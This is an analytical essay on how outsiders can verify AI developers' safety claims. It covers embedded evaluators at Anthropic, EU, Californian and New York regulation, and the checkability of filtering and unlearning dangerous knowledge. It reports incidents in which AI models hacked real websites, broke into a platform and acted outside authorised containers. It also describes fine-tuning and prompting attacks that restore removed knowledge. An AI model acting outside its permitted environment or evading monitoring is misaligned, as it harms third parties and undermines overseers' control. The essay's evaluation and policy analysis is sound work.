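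Account enforcement is harder to audit because an auditor has to read users' private conversations to judge whether staff banned the right people. But she could test much of the procedure without reading any conversations. She could use the times of alerts, reviews, bans and later requests to check whether staff acted promptly and whether the bans took effect.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

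In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

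The argument for embedding evaluators is that the public needs to know whether Anthropic's decisions are sound, but publishing some of the relevant information would help criminals or competitors. Embedded evaluators can see that information and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

Evaluators make a similar case, with more emphasis on operations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses risks from the procedures around it. For example, a tester with access only to the model cannot find out whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments. The transcripts that Anthropic came across while preparing material for METR also suggest that an outsider's presence can improve a company's records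 before the outsider reaches any conclusions.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, and access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides what falls into each category. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise.

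The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects that comparison. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent and has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The post dates from September, before Anthropic published these terms, but most of its objections still apply.

Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like METR's to AI companies would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR accepts no cash from AI companies but does accept free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

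METR can reply by pointing to its reviews. In May it called the evidence for one of Anthropic's conclusions inadequate, and in November it told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. It also disclosed that a member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

These are signs of honesty, but they don't fully answer Gyges. In both of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR criticised the argument or questioned a threshold and then agreed that catastrophic risk was low. An honest evaluator would do that if the risk was low, but so might one that was comfortable criticising its friends' methods but reluctant to contradict them on the main point.

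Some of the remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest are familiar from accounting. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. A waiting period would address the conflict created by a job offer, but it would do less about friendships in a field where many of the experts know each other.

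Gyges objects that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of employees and millions of users. How much this matters depends on the claim being checked. The auditor with 3,000 clean records got the same bound however large the log was, and two or three people with the right database access could reconcile requests with classifier scores. But the November assessment spent about 27 person-weeks on one question without settling it. A team of six couldn't examine every claim in a 186-page Risk Report at that depth before the next one came out.

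Anthropic can engage more evaluators, and a firm the size of Accenture has plenty of staff. But large consulting firms may want to sell other services to the companies they assess, a problem familiar from financial auditing. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that companies and evaluators had discussed a rule barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would worsen the shortage of evaluators and leave fewer people able to compare companies.

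Another measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the embedded teams at work. That could make interviews less useful, because an engineer may be more reluctant to mention a broken control in front of a colleague.

The objection that companies can revoke access seems the strongest of the three, and METR's experience supports it. Partway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the check would have tested an operational claim that outsiders can't examine any other way, and Anthropic was able to cancel it. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

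An evaluator can publish a company's refusal, as METR did. A company that has publicly promised access will look bad if it withdraws it, and that risk may keep most of the arrangement in place. The threat of publicity is less effective against small refusals, which attract little attention and can usually be justified one at a time.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is meant to make OpenAI's refusals visible. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers. A formal attestation is still the company's word, but it is more useful than a remark in an interview because OpenAI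 has to stand behind it.

Even visible refusals may change nothing if nobody with power acts on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Bank examiners have legal authority, as Gyges points out, and a bank can't ask them to leave. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal for how governments could help, covering who pays the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

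## What regulators can demand

METR can work inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, but legislators can empower a regulator to test models and obtain records without the developer's consent. The regulator can use either power to check a claim. Legislators can also punish false statements and require developers to report incidents. These two measures don't verify claims, but they discourage developers from making false ones or leaving out awkward facts.

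### Which claims each power reaches

A regulator with the power to test models can test claims about capability and robustness. If the evaluator in the imaginary case worked for such a regulator, she could order the developer to hand over the model without safeguards, and the developer couldn't refuse just because it expected a bad result. But her 60 failures would be no better as evidence, because they would still depend on how well she elicited the model's capabilities and on whether the public gets the version she tested.

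To check operational claims, regulators need the power to obtain records. A regulator could demand the list of routes to a model, the number of requests on each route and the classifier's scores, then reconcile them as an auditor would. A legal order can't guarantee complete records, because an engineer may forget to list a route, but it does make deliberate omissions riskier. A law could also let the regulator demand records from cloud companies and data-labelling vendors, whose counts the developer can't alter.

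A duty to report incidents covers failures that the developer notices and that fit the law's definition. If a developer reports nothing for a year, that could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody checked for failures.

Regulators can penalize any false claim, but how well a penalty deters lying depends on the chance of getting caught. A $1 million fine with a 5% chance of discovery costs a liar $50,000 on average, which is little for a large AI company. If a developer falsely claims that its model can't write an exploit, any outsider who gets the model to write one can expose the lie, but a false claim that classifiers run on all traffic may never be discovered. The same fine therefore deters lies about capabilities more than lies about operations, unless whistleblower protections let employees who know the truth report it safely.

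None of these measures would have been certain to expose the eleven months when Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on its contractor platforms. Anthropic couldn't report a gap it didn't know about, and penalties for lying don't apply to honest mistakes. A regulator that tested the public product or demanded the normal logs would also have missed the gap. To find it, the regulator would have needed staff who knew to ask for separate counts of requests answered and requests screened.

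### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

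The EU AI Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If that access included the software that serves the model, an evaluator might find a setting that turns off a classifier. She could easily miss that setting if she only queried the public product.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing an information request. Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

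So far the AI Office has used these powers gently. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues (discussions with providers about their safety practices) as the office's first tool of choice, and planned to continue them after August. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

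The Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

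A voluntary Code of Practice details the Act's provisions on outside evaluation, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They are exempt in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

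Neither the Act nor the Code requires an outside audit of operational safeguards, such as a check that classifiers run on every route or that bans keep people out. The AI Office could demand the records and check the safeguards itself, but it doesn't have to.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, rely mainly on disclosure. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York agreed amendments that bring its law closer to California's, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the EU's law, neither gives a regulator a general power to order tests of a model.

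| | California, as signed | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that one has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Outside audit of operational safeguards | Not required | Not required |

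California's law requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their risks and safeguards, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much they must use them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company's proposals go further than either state's law because they would require regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. This makes some operational claims enforceable, such as a promise in the framework to screen all traffic. The risk of a penalty also gives the developer a reason to promise less, for instance to screen "most" traffic instead of "all".

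The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The exception is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it limits a developer's incentive to check whether its claims are true. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An engineer could use the channel to report that a classifier was switched off.

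Many safeguard failures don't count as incidents. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a definition close to California's, covering theft or malicious modification of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. As far as anyone knows, neither the contractor gap nor the theft of the API key that gave vendors' workers access to Mythos Preview meets any of these conditions. Anthropic disclosed both, but under this definition no reporting deadline would have applied.

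A legislature could fix this by also requiring developers to report safeguard failures that cause no harm, such as a required classifier being off for more than a day. Regulators would receive many more reports, most of them about trivial outages, but they would also learn how often each developer's safeguards stop working.

### Two requests for evidence

Legislators can also ask companies for evidence directly. On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic US representative, wrote to Anthropic about the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had hacked real websites. The company replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that Anthropic had neither released the logs nor fully answered most of his questions.

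Casar wanted to know which time period, models and types of evaluation Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it found were the only ones. Anthropic could have described the review's coverage in a paragraph without revealing anything useful to a competitor. The company's wider search later found a fourth incident.

Casar also asked how many times in the past year a model running inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic's reply hadn't addressed this. This question is harder to answer accurately, because the company can count only the escapes it noticed. By its own account, the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months.

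In the August reply, Anthropic said that it had begun reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate the claim about safeguards while it withheld the logs. With the logs, an outsider could replay the same sessions through the production classifiers to see whether they intervened, and others could repeat the test.

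Casar asked for full answers by 15 September. He could do little to enforce that date, because a member of Congress acting alone can't issue a subpoena, though a committee can. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so his party will then run the committees.

The second request came from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 27 November 2026, it asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and requested the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December for the commercial reasons the company had already given for the redactions. She accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

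Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. His argument is stronger than Anthropic's. The company's stated concern is that competitors would learn something, and they would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but White's letter doesn't mention them.

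Even with the full report, the committee would have only METR's account of the evidence, but it could judge whether the redactions changed readers' impression of the report. Commons committees can order people to produce documents, though Parliament has few practical ways to punish a refusal, especially by a company based abroad.

### Amodei's proposals

A few days before White's letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and control the pace of progress across the industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single company that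 defects could endanger the public.

Under the proposal, government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, or even its training or internal use. It would have to follow a defined process so that its decisions weren't arbitrary or secret. These tests would mostly check capability claims and the robustness of safeguards.

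The embedded evaluators would matter more for operational claims. Amodei wants the law to give them "roughly employee-like access" to every frontier company's safety practices and risk controls. This is a substantial change from Anthropic's June framework, which would give an evaluator the most capable models, unredacted reports and reasonable answers to her questions, but doesn't mention logs. Under that framework, she could read that classifiers ran on all traffic and have the company sincerely confirm it, but she would have no right to check for herself.

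The June framework would also have evaluators publish a review of each risk report, saying whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they affected anything important. A reader of the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about risk to someone who had read the full version. Only a person with both versions can check this, so the standard depends on the evaluator being free to say when a report fails it. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random.

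According to the finance commentator Parekh (2026), Amodei also wants federal law to let states go further in most areas, and thinks complying with federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Lawsuits could help with verification, because an American court can make a company give plaintiffs its internal records. But people would need to know enough about a failure before they could sue over it.

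### Capture, cost and secrecy

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, arguing that large companies could afford to comply and small ones couldn't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him describing the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that they wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September, he also suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

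Fixed costs fall harder on smaller companies. If testing and evaluators cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $20 billion. How much this matters depends on which companies the rules cover. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup adapting a small model for a law firm would be exempt.

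Sacks's objection would be stronger if a law dropped those thresholds. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train, which could extend the law to much smaller companies. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If legislators spare small developers the cost of verification, they have to accept that nobody checks those developers' claims.

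Rules criticised as regulatory capture may still be good. A company may favour a rule because it burdens rivals, but the rule may still expose false claims, including that company's own. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs would burden Anthropic as well as its competitors. A better test for capture than the company's motive is whether it can choose its evaluators, define what counts as an incident or decide what the evaluators can publish.

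Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei's proposals for a different reason. Responding to a September essay, he argued that the public can't rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. Sacks concludes from the industry's self-interest that the government should reject the plan, while Karpf's argument suggests that it should take the powers and give the companies less say in how to use them. Amodei's November proposals partly meet Karpf's point, since they would let the government block a model. But they are still proposals, and the accord the companies signed at the White House is voluntary.

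Confidentiality hinders public verification more than it hinders regulators. A law can let officials read material that would help criminals or competitors, and punish officials who leak it. Anthropic proposes exempting incident reports to the government from public records laws, as state law already does. The public then has to trust the regulator's conclusions instead of the developer's. That is an improvement if the regulator has no stake in the company's success, but a government that buys AI for its military and intelligence agencies may have one.

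### Enough people to use the powers

A regulator also needs staff who can do the work. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers were about to begin. METR spent about 27 person-weeks examining one question at Anthropic. If 36 people each worked 45 weeks a year and did nothing else, they could examine about 60 questions a year in that depth, or 12 for each of five large developers. But they also have to test models, read reports and deal with many smaller providers.

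A legal requirement to evaluate models before release can fail if the regulator has a deadline and too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If developers released twelve models in a quarter and CAISI could evaluate only eight, four could be released without a finished evaluation. Removing the deadline would prevent this, but an understaffed agency could then delay a harmless product for months.

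Governments could rely on private evaluators instead, but these are also scarce. The Institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private evaluation industry. Anthropic's framework would start with private evaluators and let a government agency supplement or replace them later. Either arrangement would need people who can judge how well a test elicited a model's capabilities, and others who can reconcile two sets of logs. AI companies can usually pay both groups more than a government can.

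## Whether easier checking favours removing dangerous knowledge

Regulators and auditors don't have enough people to check every safeguard, and they would have less to check if models lacked dangerous knowledge. This suggests an argument that developers should remove such knowledge where they can, instead of guarding access to it. Outsiders can test whether a model lacks a piece of dangerous knowledge, but they mostly can't test whether a developer's access controls keep that knowledge from the wrong people, and safety claims that outsiders can test deserve more trust than claims they can't.

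However, the evidence on how well removing dangerous knowledge works is mixed, and a safeguard that is easier to check doesn't always protect people better.

### Filtering and unlearning

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data. Or it can train the model on unfiltered data and try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning.

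In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A keyword filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology. In one version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

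Unlearning takes less compute because the developer doesn't have to train a new model from scratch. One common method, RMU, trains the finished model so that dangerous text produces scrambled internal activations, while activations for other text stay roughly unchanged.

If filtering worked, the model never learned the dangerous knowledge, so an outsider needs to test how hard it is to teach the model that knowledge. With an unlearned model, she needs to test whether the knowledge it once had is still there.

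### Probing, retraining and supplying the answer

An outsider would probably start by asking the model questions about the removed subject. A badly designed test can make the model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a four-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a second version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and they had no apparent loss of general knowledge.

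The way a model is questioned can also make removal look more successful than it is. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two unlearning methods and found that rephrasing a question, or showing the model five examples first, could raise its accuracy more than tenfold.

A more demanding test is to retrain the model on the missing subject, which requires the weights or the developer's help. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. The filtered models' scores improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model's, according to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026).

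Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one run of this fine-tuning cost about $50 in computing time. They conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, but the models hadn't caught up by the end of the run, so a full recovery might cost more. O'Brien and colleagues expected suitable data to be a bigger obstacle than computing time. The dataset and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make.

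When a retrained model answers correctly, the tester needs to know whether it learned the fact during retraining or kept it through unlearning. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from those. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

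An attacker may not need dangerous data to undo unlearning. Doshi and Stickland recovered almost all of the lost performance by training on unrelated text. *KUDA* (2026) notes that storing the weights at lower precision can also bring knowledge back, and concludes that existing unlearning methods tend to obscure knowledge rather than remove it. By contrast, when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, the models' knowledge of biological threats didn't improve.

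*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that retraining easily reverses unlearning because unlearning changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations. A method that targets the minor components lost much less of its effect after retraining. But researchers haven't solved the problem in general. The unlearning method in *BLADE* (August 2026) was still weakened when its developers retrained the model on the forgotten material.

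Filtering is not always much more durable than unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model trained without medical documents needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as the largest unlearned model to regain normal performance on medical text. A model trained with individual medical tokens removed, instead of whole documents, needed 13 times as many as the unlearned model.

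*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also tested the removal of medical knowledge. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Another model, which was trained to do badly on medical documents at regular intervals during its original training, needed 2.09 million tokens. This was about 20 times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the tokens in the original training run. Predicting medical text is easier than answering medical questions, so these figures may exaggerate how quickly useful knowledge returns.

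Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, studied models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. They trained some models without viral proteins or their close relatives. Restoring the largest model's performance on viral proteins cost between $47 and $79, and most of the necessary data is public. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

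Finally, the tester can put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered these well. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts how a finished model processes dangerous text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

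Testers can take some of these attacks from *TamperBench* (2026), which provides a shared set of attacks on model weights and standard ways of scoring them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some attacks on model weights correlates with the success of held-out prompt-based attacks. Retraining a model may therefore give evaluators some warning about prompts nobody has tried yet.

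An outsider with the weights can run all these tests without asking the developer what happened on its servers, which supports the claim that removal is easier to check than access controls. But the tests only measure roughly how much effort it takes to restore the knowledge with the methods she tried. A developer that says its model "lacks" the knowledge is making a stronger claim, and like any claim of inability, it could be proved wrong by a method nobody has tried.

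### Whether the filter ran, and whether it worked

"We filtered the training data" is an operational claim, because it describes what the developer's staff did with a huge collection of text that outsiders usually can't see. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies could filter their data "and who knows if they do it".

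A developer can also filter its data in good faith and still fail to remove the knowledge. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from snippets in documents that were otherwise in English. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that recognises only part of the material it is meant to remove. They left half of the training data unlabelled, so the filter let all of that half through. The resulting model knew the subjects the filter was meant to remove about as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training.

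The safety of a release depends on what the model can do, so an outsider doesn't have to establish that the filter ran. She can retrain the model and see how quickly it learns the dangerous knowledge. Measuring how much the filter contributed is harder, because she would need an unfiltered version for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues published one, but a company that thinks its unfiltered model is dangerous has good reason not to.

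In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3 in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found Moonshot unusually frank about how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits. But Moonshot had not yet released the weights, only promised to do so by 4 November, and Maier pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until it did.

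Once outsiders have K3.1 Pro's weights, they can repeat the tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran on the earlier Kimi K3 and see whether the scores fall. They should also try retraining the model, because hacking knowledge from its original training may still be there. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as built on the same base as K3, with the main differences in later training. O'Brien thought the results on Moonshot's private tests looked weak, and worried that headlines about the reduction would leave this out. An attacker could also use K3 instead, which is already open-weight.

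### Search tools, reasoning and lost science

A model with a search tool can look up information that its developer left out of its training data. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues argued that such a model would offer limited extra help, since a person could use the search tool directly. By autumn 2026 O'Brien no longer found this convincing. He wrote that he knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments. He also worried that the 2025 paper had given "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and he now says that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models.

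This objection weakens the case that removal protects people, but it doesn't make removal harder for outsiders to check. A tester can give the filtered model a search tool and relevant papers and see what it achieves. She may well find that it does better than the developer suggested.

A stronger model might not need to search for the missing knowledge. A reader of O'Brien's announcement argued that a model which had never read about bombs might work out how to build one from general physics and chemistry. Preventing that would mean removing so much science or reasoning ability that the model would be much less useful.

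Evidence is limited on whether models can work out knowledge removed from their training data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some families of viral proteins from the training data of protein models, performance on other families hardly changed, which suggests that the models needed examples from a family to do well on it. But fine-tuning a filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of the original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Protein models don't reason in words, so both results are weak evidence about what a chatbot could work out.

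In these experiments, filtering usually had a larger effect on larger models. With token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. But Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest in Roland and colleagues' study had 5 billion. The trend may not continue up to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, particularly since larger models also tend to be better at reasoning.

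Removal also takes knowledge away from people with good uses for it. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to develop biological weapons, and concede that the two may be impossible to separate cleanly where the overlap is large. O'Brien and colleagues saw no clear damage to performance on school and college biology tests. But virologists need much more than college biology, and those tests wouldn't show what knowledge they had lost access to.

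Glarou and Jaggi found that removing medical knowledge also did some damage to biology, a neighbouring subject. In their filtered model with about 1 billion parameters, performance on biology questions worsened about a third as much as performance on medical questions. When they also suppressed medical knowledge during training, the ratio fell to about a seventh, though performance on both subjects worsened more than with filtering alone. More precise methods may therefore reduce the loss to researchers, but a developer that wants to be sure it has removed everything dangerous will probably remove some useful science too.

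### When an unchecked gate protects better

Suppose outsiders are 95% confident that removal stops half of the people who want dangerous help. The other half can retrain the model or supply the missing information. Outsiders are only 70% confident that another developer's gate works as described, but if it does, it stops 99% of them. If either safeguard stops nobody when it doesn't work as described, the average shares stopped are

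removal: 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 48%
gate: 0.70 × 0.99 ≈ 69%

The gate does better on average even though outsiders are less sure about it. Removal would do better only if their confidence in the gate fell below about 48%. So the claim that deserves more reliance doesn't necessarily describe the better safeguard.

Outsiders would have to base the 70% in this calculation largely on what the developer told them, and Anthropic's unscreened contractor platforms show that a developer can be honestly mistaken about its own access controls. A regulator might reasonably use a lower figure. It might also give less credit to safeguards it can't check, to encourage developers to build ones it can. This seems to me the best version of the argument from checkability, because it doesn't depend on removal being the stronger safeguard today.

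If regulators judge the removal of dangerous knowledge by a public test, a developer could remove the facts on that test and leave in the practical knowledge, which an attacker needs more than those facts. To prevent this, regulators would have to change the questions regularly and keep some of them secret.

A developer can't keep a classifier running on a copy of an open-weight model that somebody else controls, so the realistic alternatives to removing dangerous knowledge are releasing the model with that knowledge intact or not releasing it. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve, and wants developers to invest in techniques that also prevent a model from learning or using the knowledge later.

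### Three failures compared

Suppose two developers each host a model and keep its weights private. One filtered information about making dangerous viruses out of the training data, and argues that its model is safe because it can't help anyone make them. The other didn't filter the data, and relies on classifiers, monitoring and bans to prevent misuse. The table compares how failures would weaken each safety argument.

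| Failure | Loss for the removed model | Loss for the gated model | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Attackers can now retrain the model | All protection from classifiers, monitoring and bans | The developer, if its security works; outsiders, if the weights appear in public |
| A route runs without classifiers | None, if the route serves the filtered weights | All classifier protection on that route | The developer, if it compares requests with classifier scores; outsiders, probably only by a tip |
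| Someone finds a better elicitation method | Possibly the whole argument, for every copy | Little, unless the method also gets past the classifiers | Anyone who tries the method on the removed model; for the gated model, a red team or the developer's monitoring |

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model gives limited protection if its weights are stolen. Someone who can steal the weights of a leading model can probably also fine-tune it, or pay somebody who can. If the main cost of restoring the knowledge is less than $100 of computing time, filtering would barely slow such a thief down. Filtering would help more if the data needed to restore the knowledge were secret or expensive to produce. It would also help if the weights leaked to people with little technical skill, at least until somebody published a retrained copy.

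Outsiders can estimate in advance how bad a theft would be. They can retrain the model whose dangerous knowledge was removed, staying within a thief's likely budget, and test the gated model with its safeguards off. Neither test would show whether a theft had happened.

The case for removing dangerous knowledge is clearest when some people can reach a model without going through its classifiers. Suppose a model guarded by classifiers and a model with the knowledge removed each normally give useful help to 2 of every 100 would-be attackers, but 10 of the 100 find a route without classifiers. The guarded model then helps all 10 of those and about 2 of the other 90, or about 12 in total, while the model without the knowledge still helps 2. If Anthropic's contractors had been using a model that lacked the relevant biology knowledge, the eleven months without classifiers would have mattered much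 less.

This advantage depends on which weights the route serves. A developer might keep an unfiltered version for vetted scientists and send other users to it by mistake. Outsiders would then again need to check which version answered each request.

A better elicitation method weakens the safety case for a model with dangerous knowledge removed more than for a capable model behind access controls. Suppose a researcher finds that a search tool and 20 well-chosen papers restore most of what the training-data filter took out. The developer would have to train a new model to use a better filter. If it hosts the model, it can add classifiers, but if it has published the weights, it can't recall them. The developer of the access-controlled model had already assumed that its model was capable, so the discovery changes little unless the method also gets past the classifiers. In that case, the developer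 can retrain them within days or weeks.

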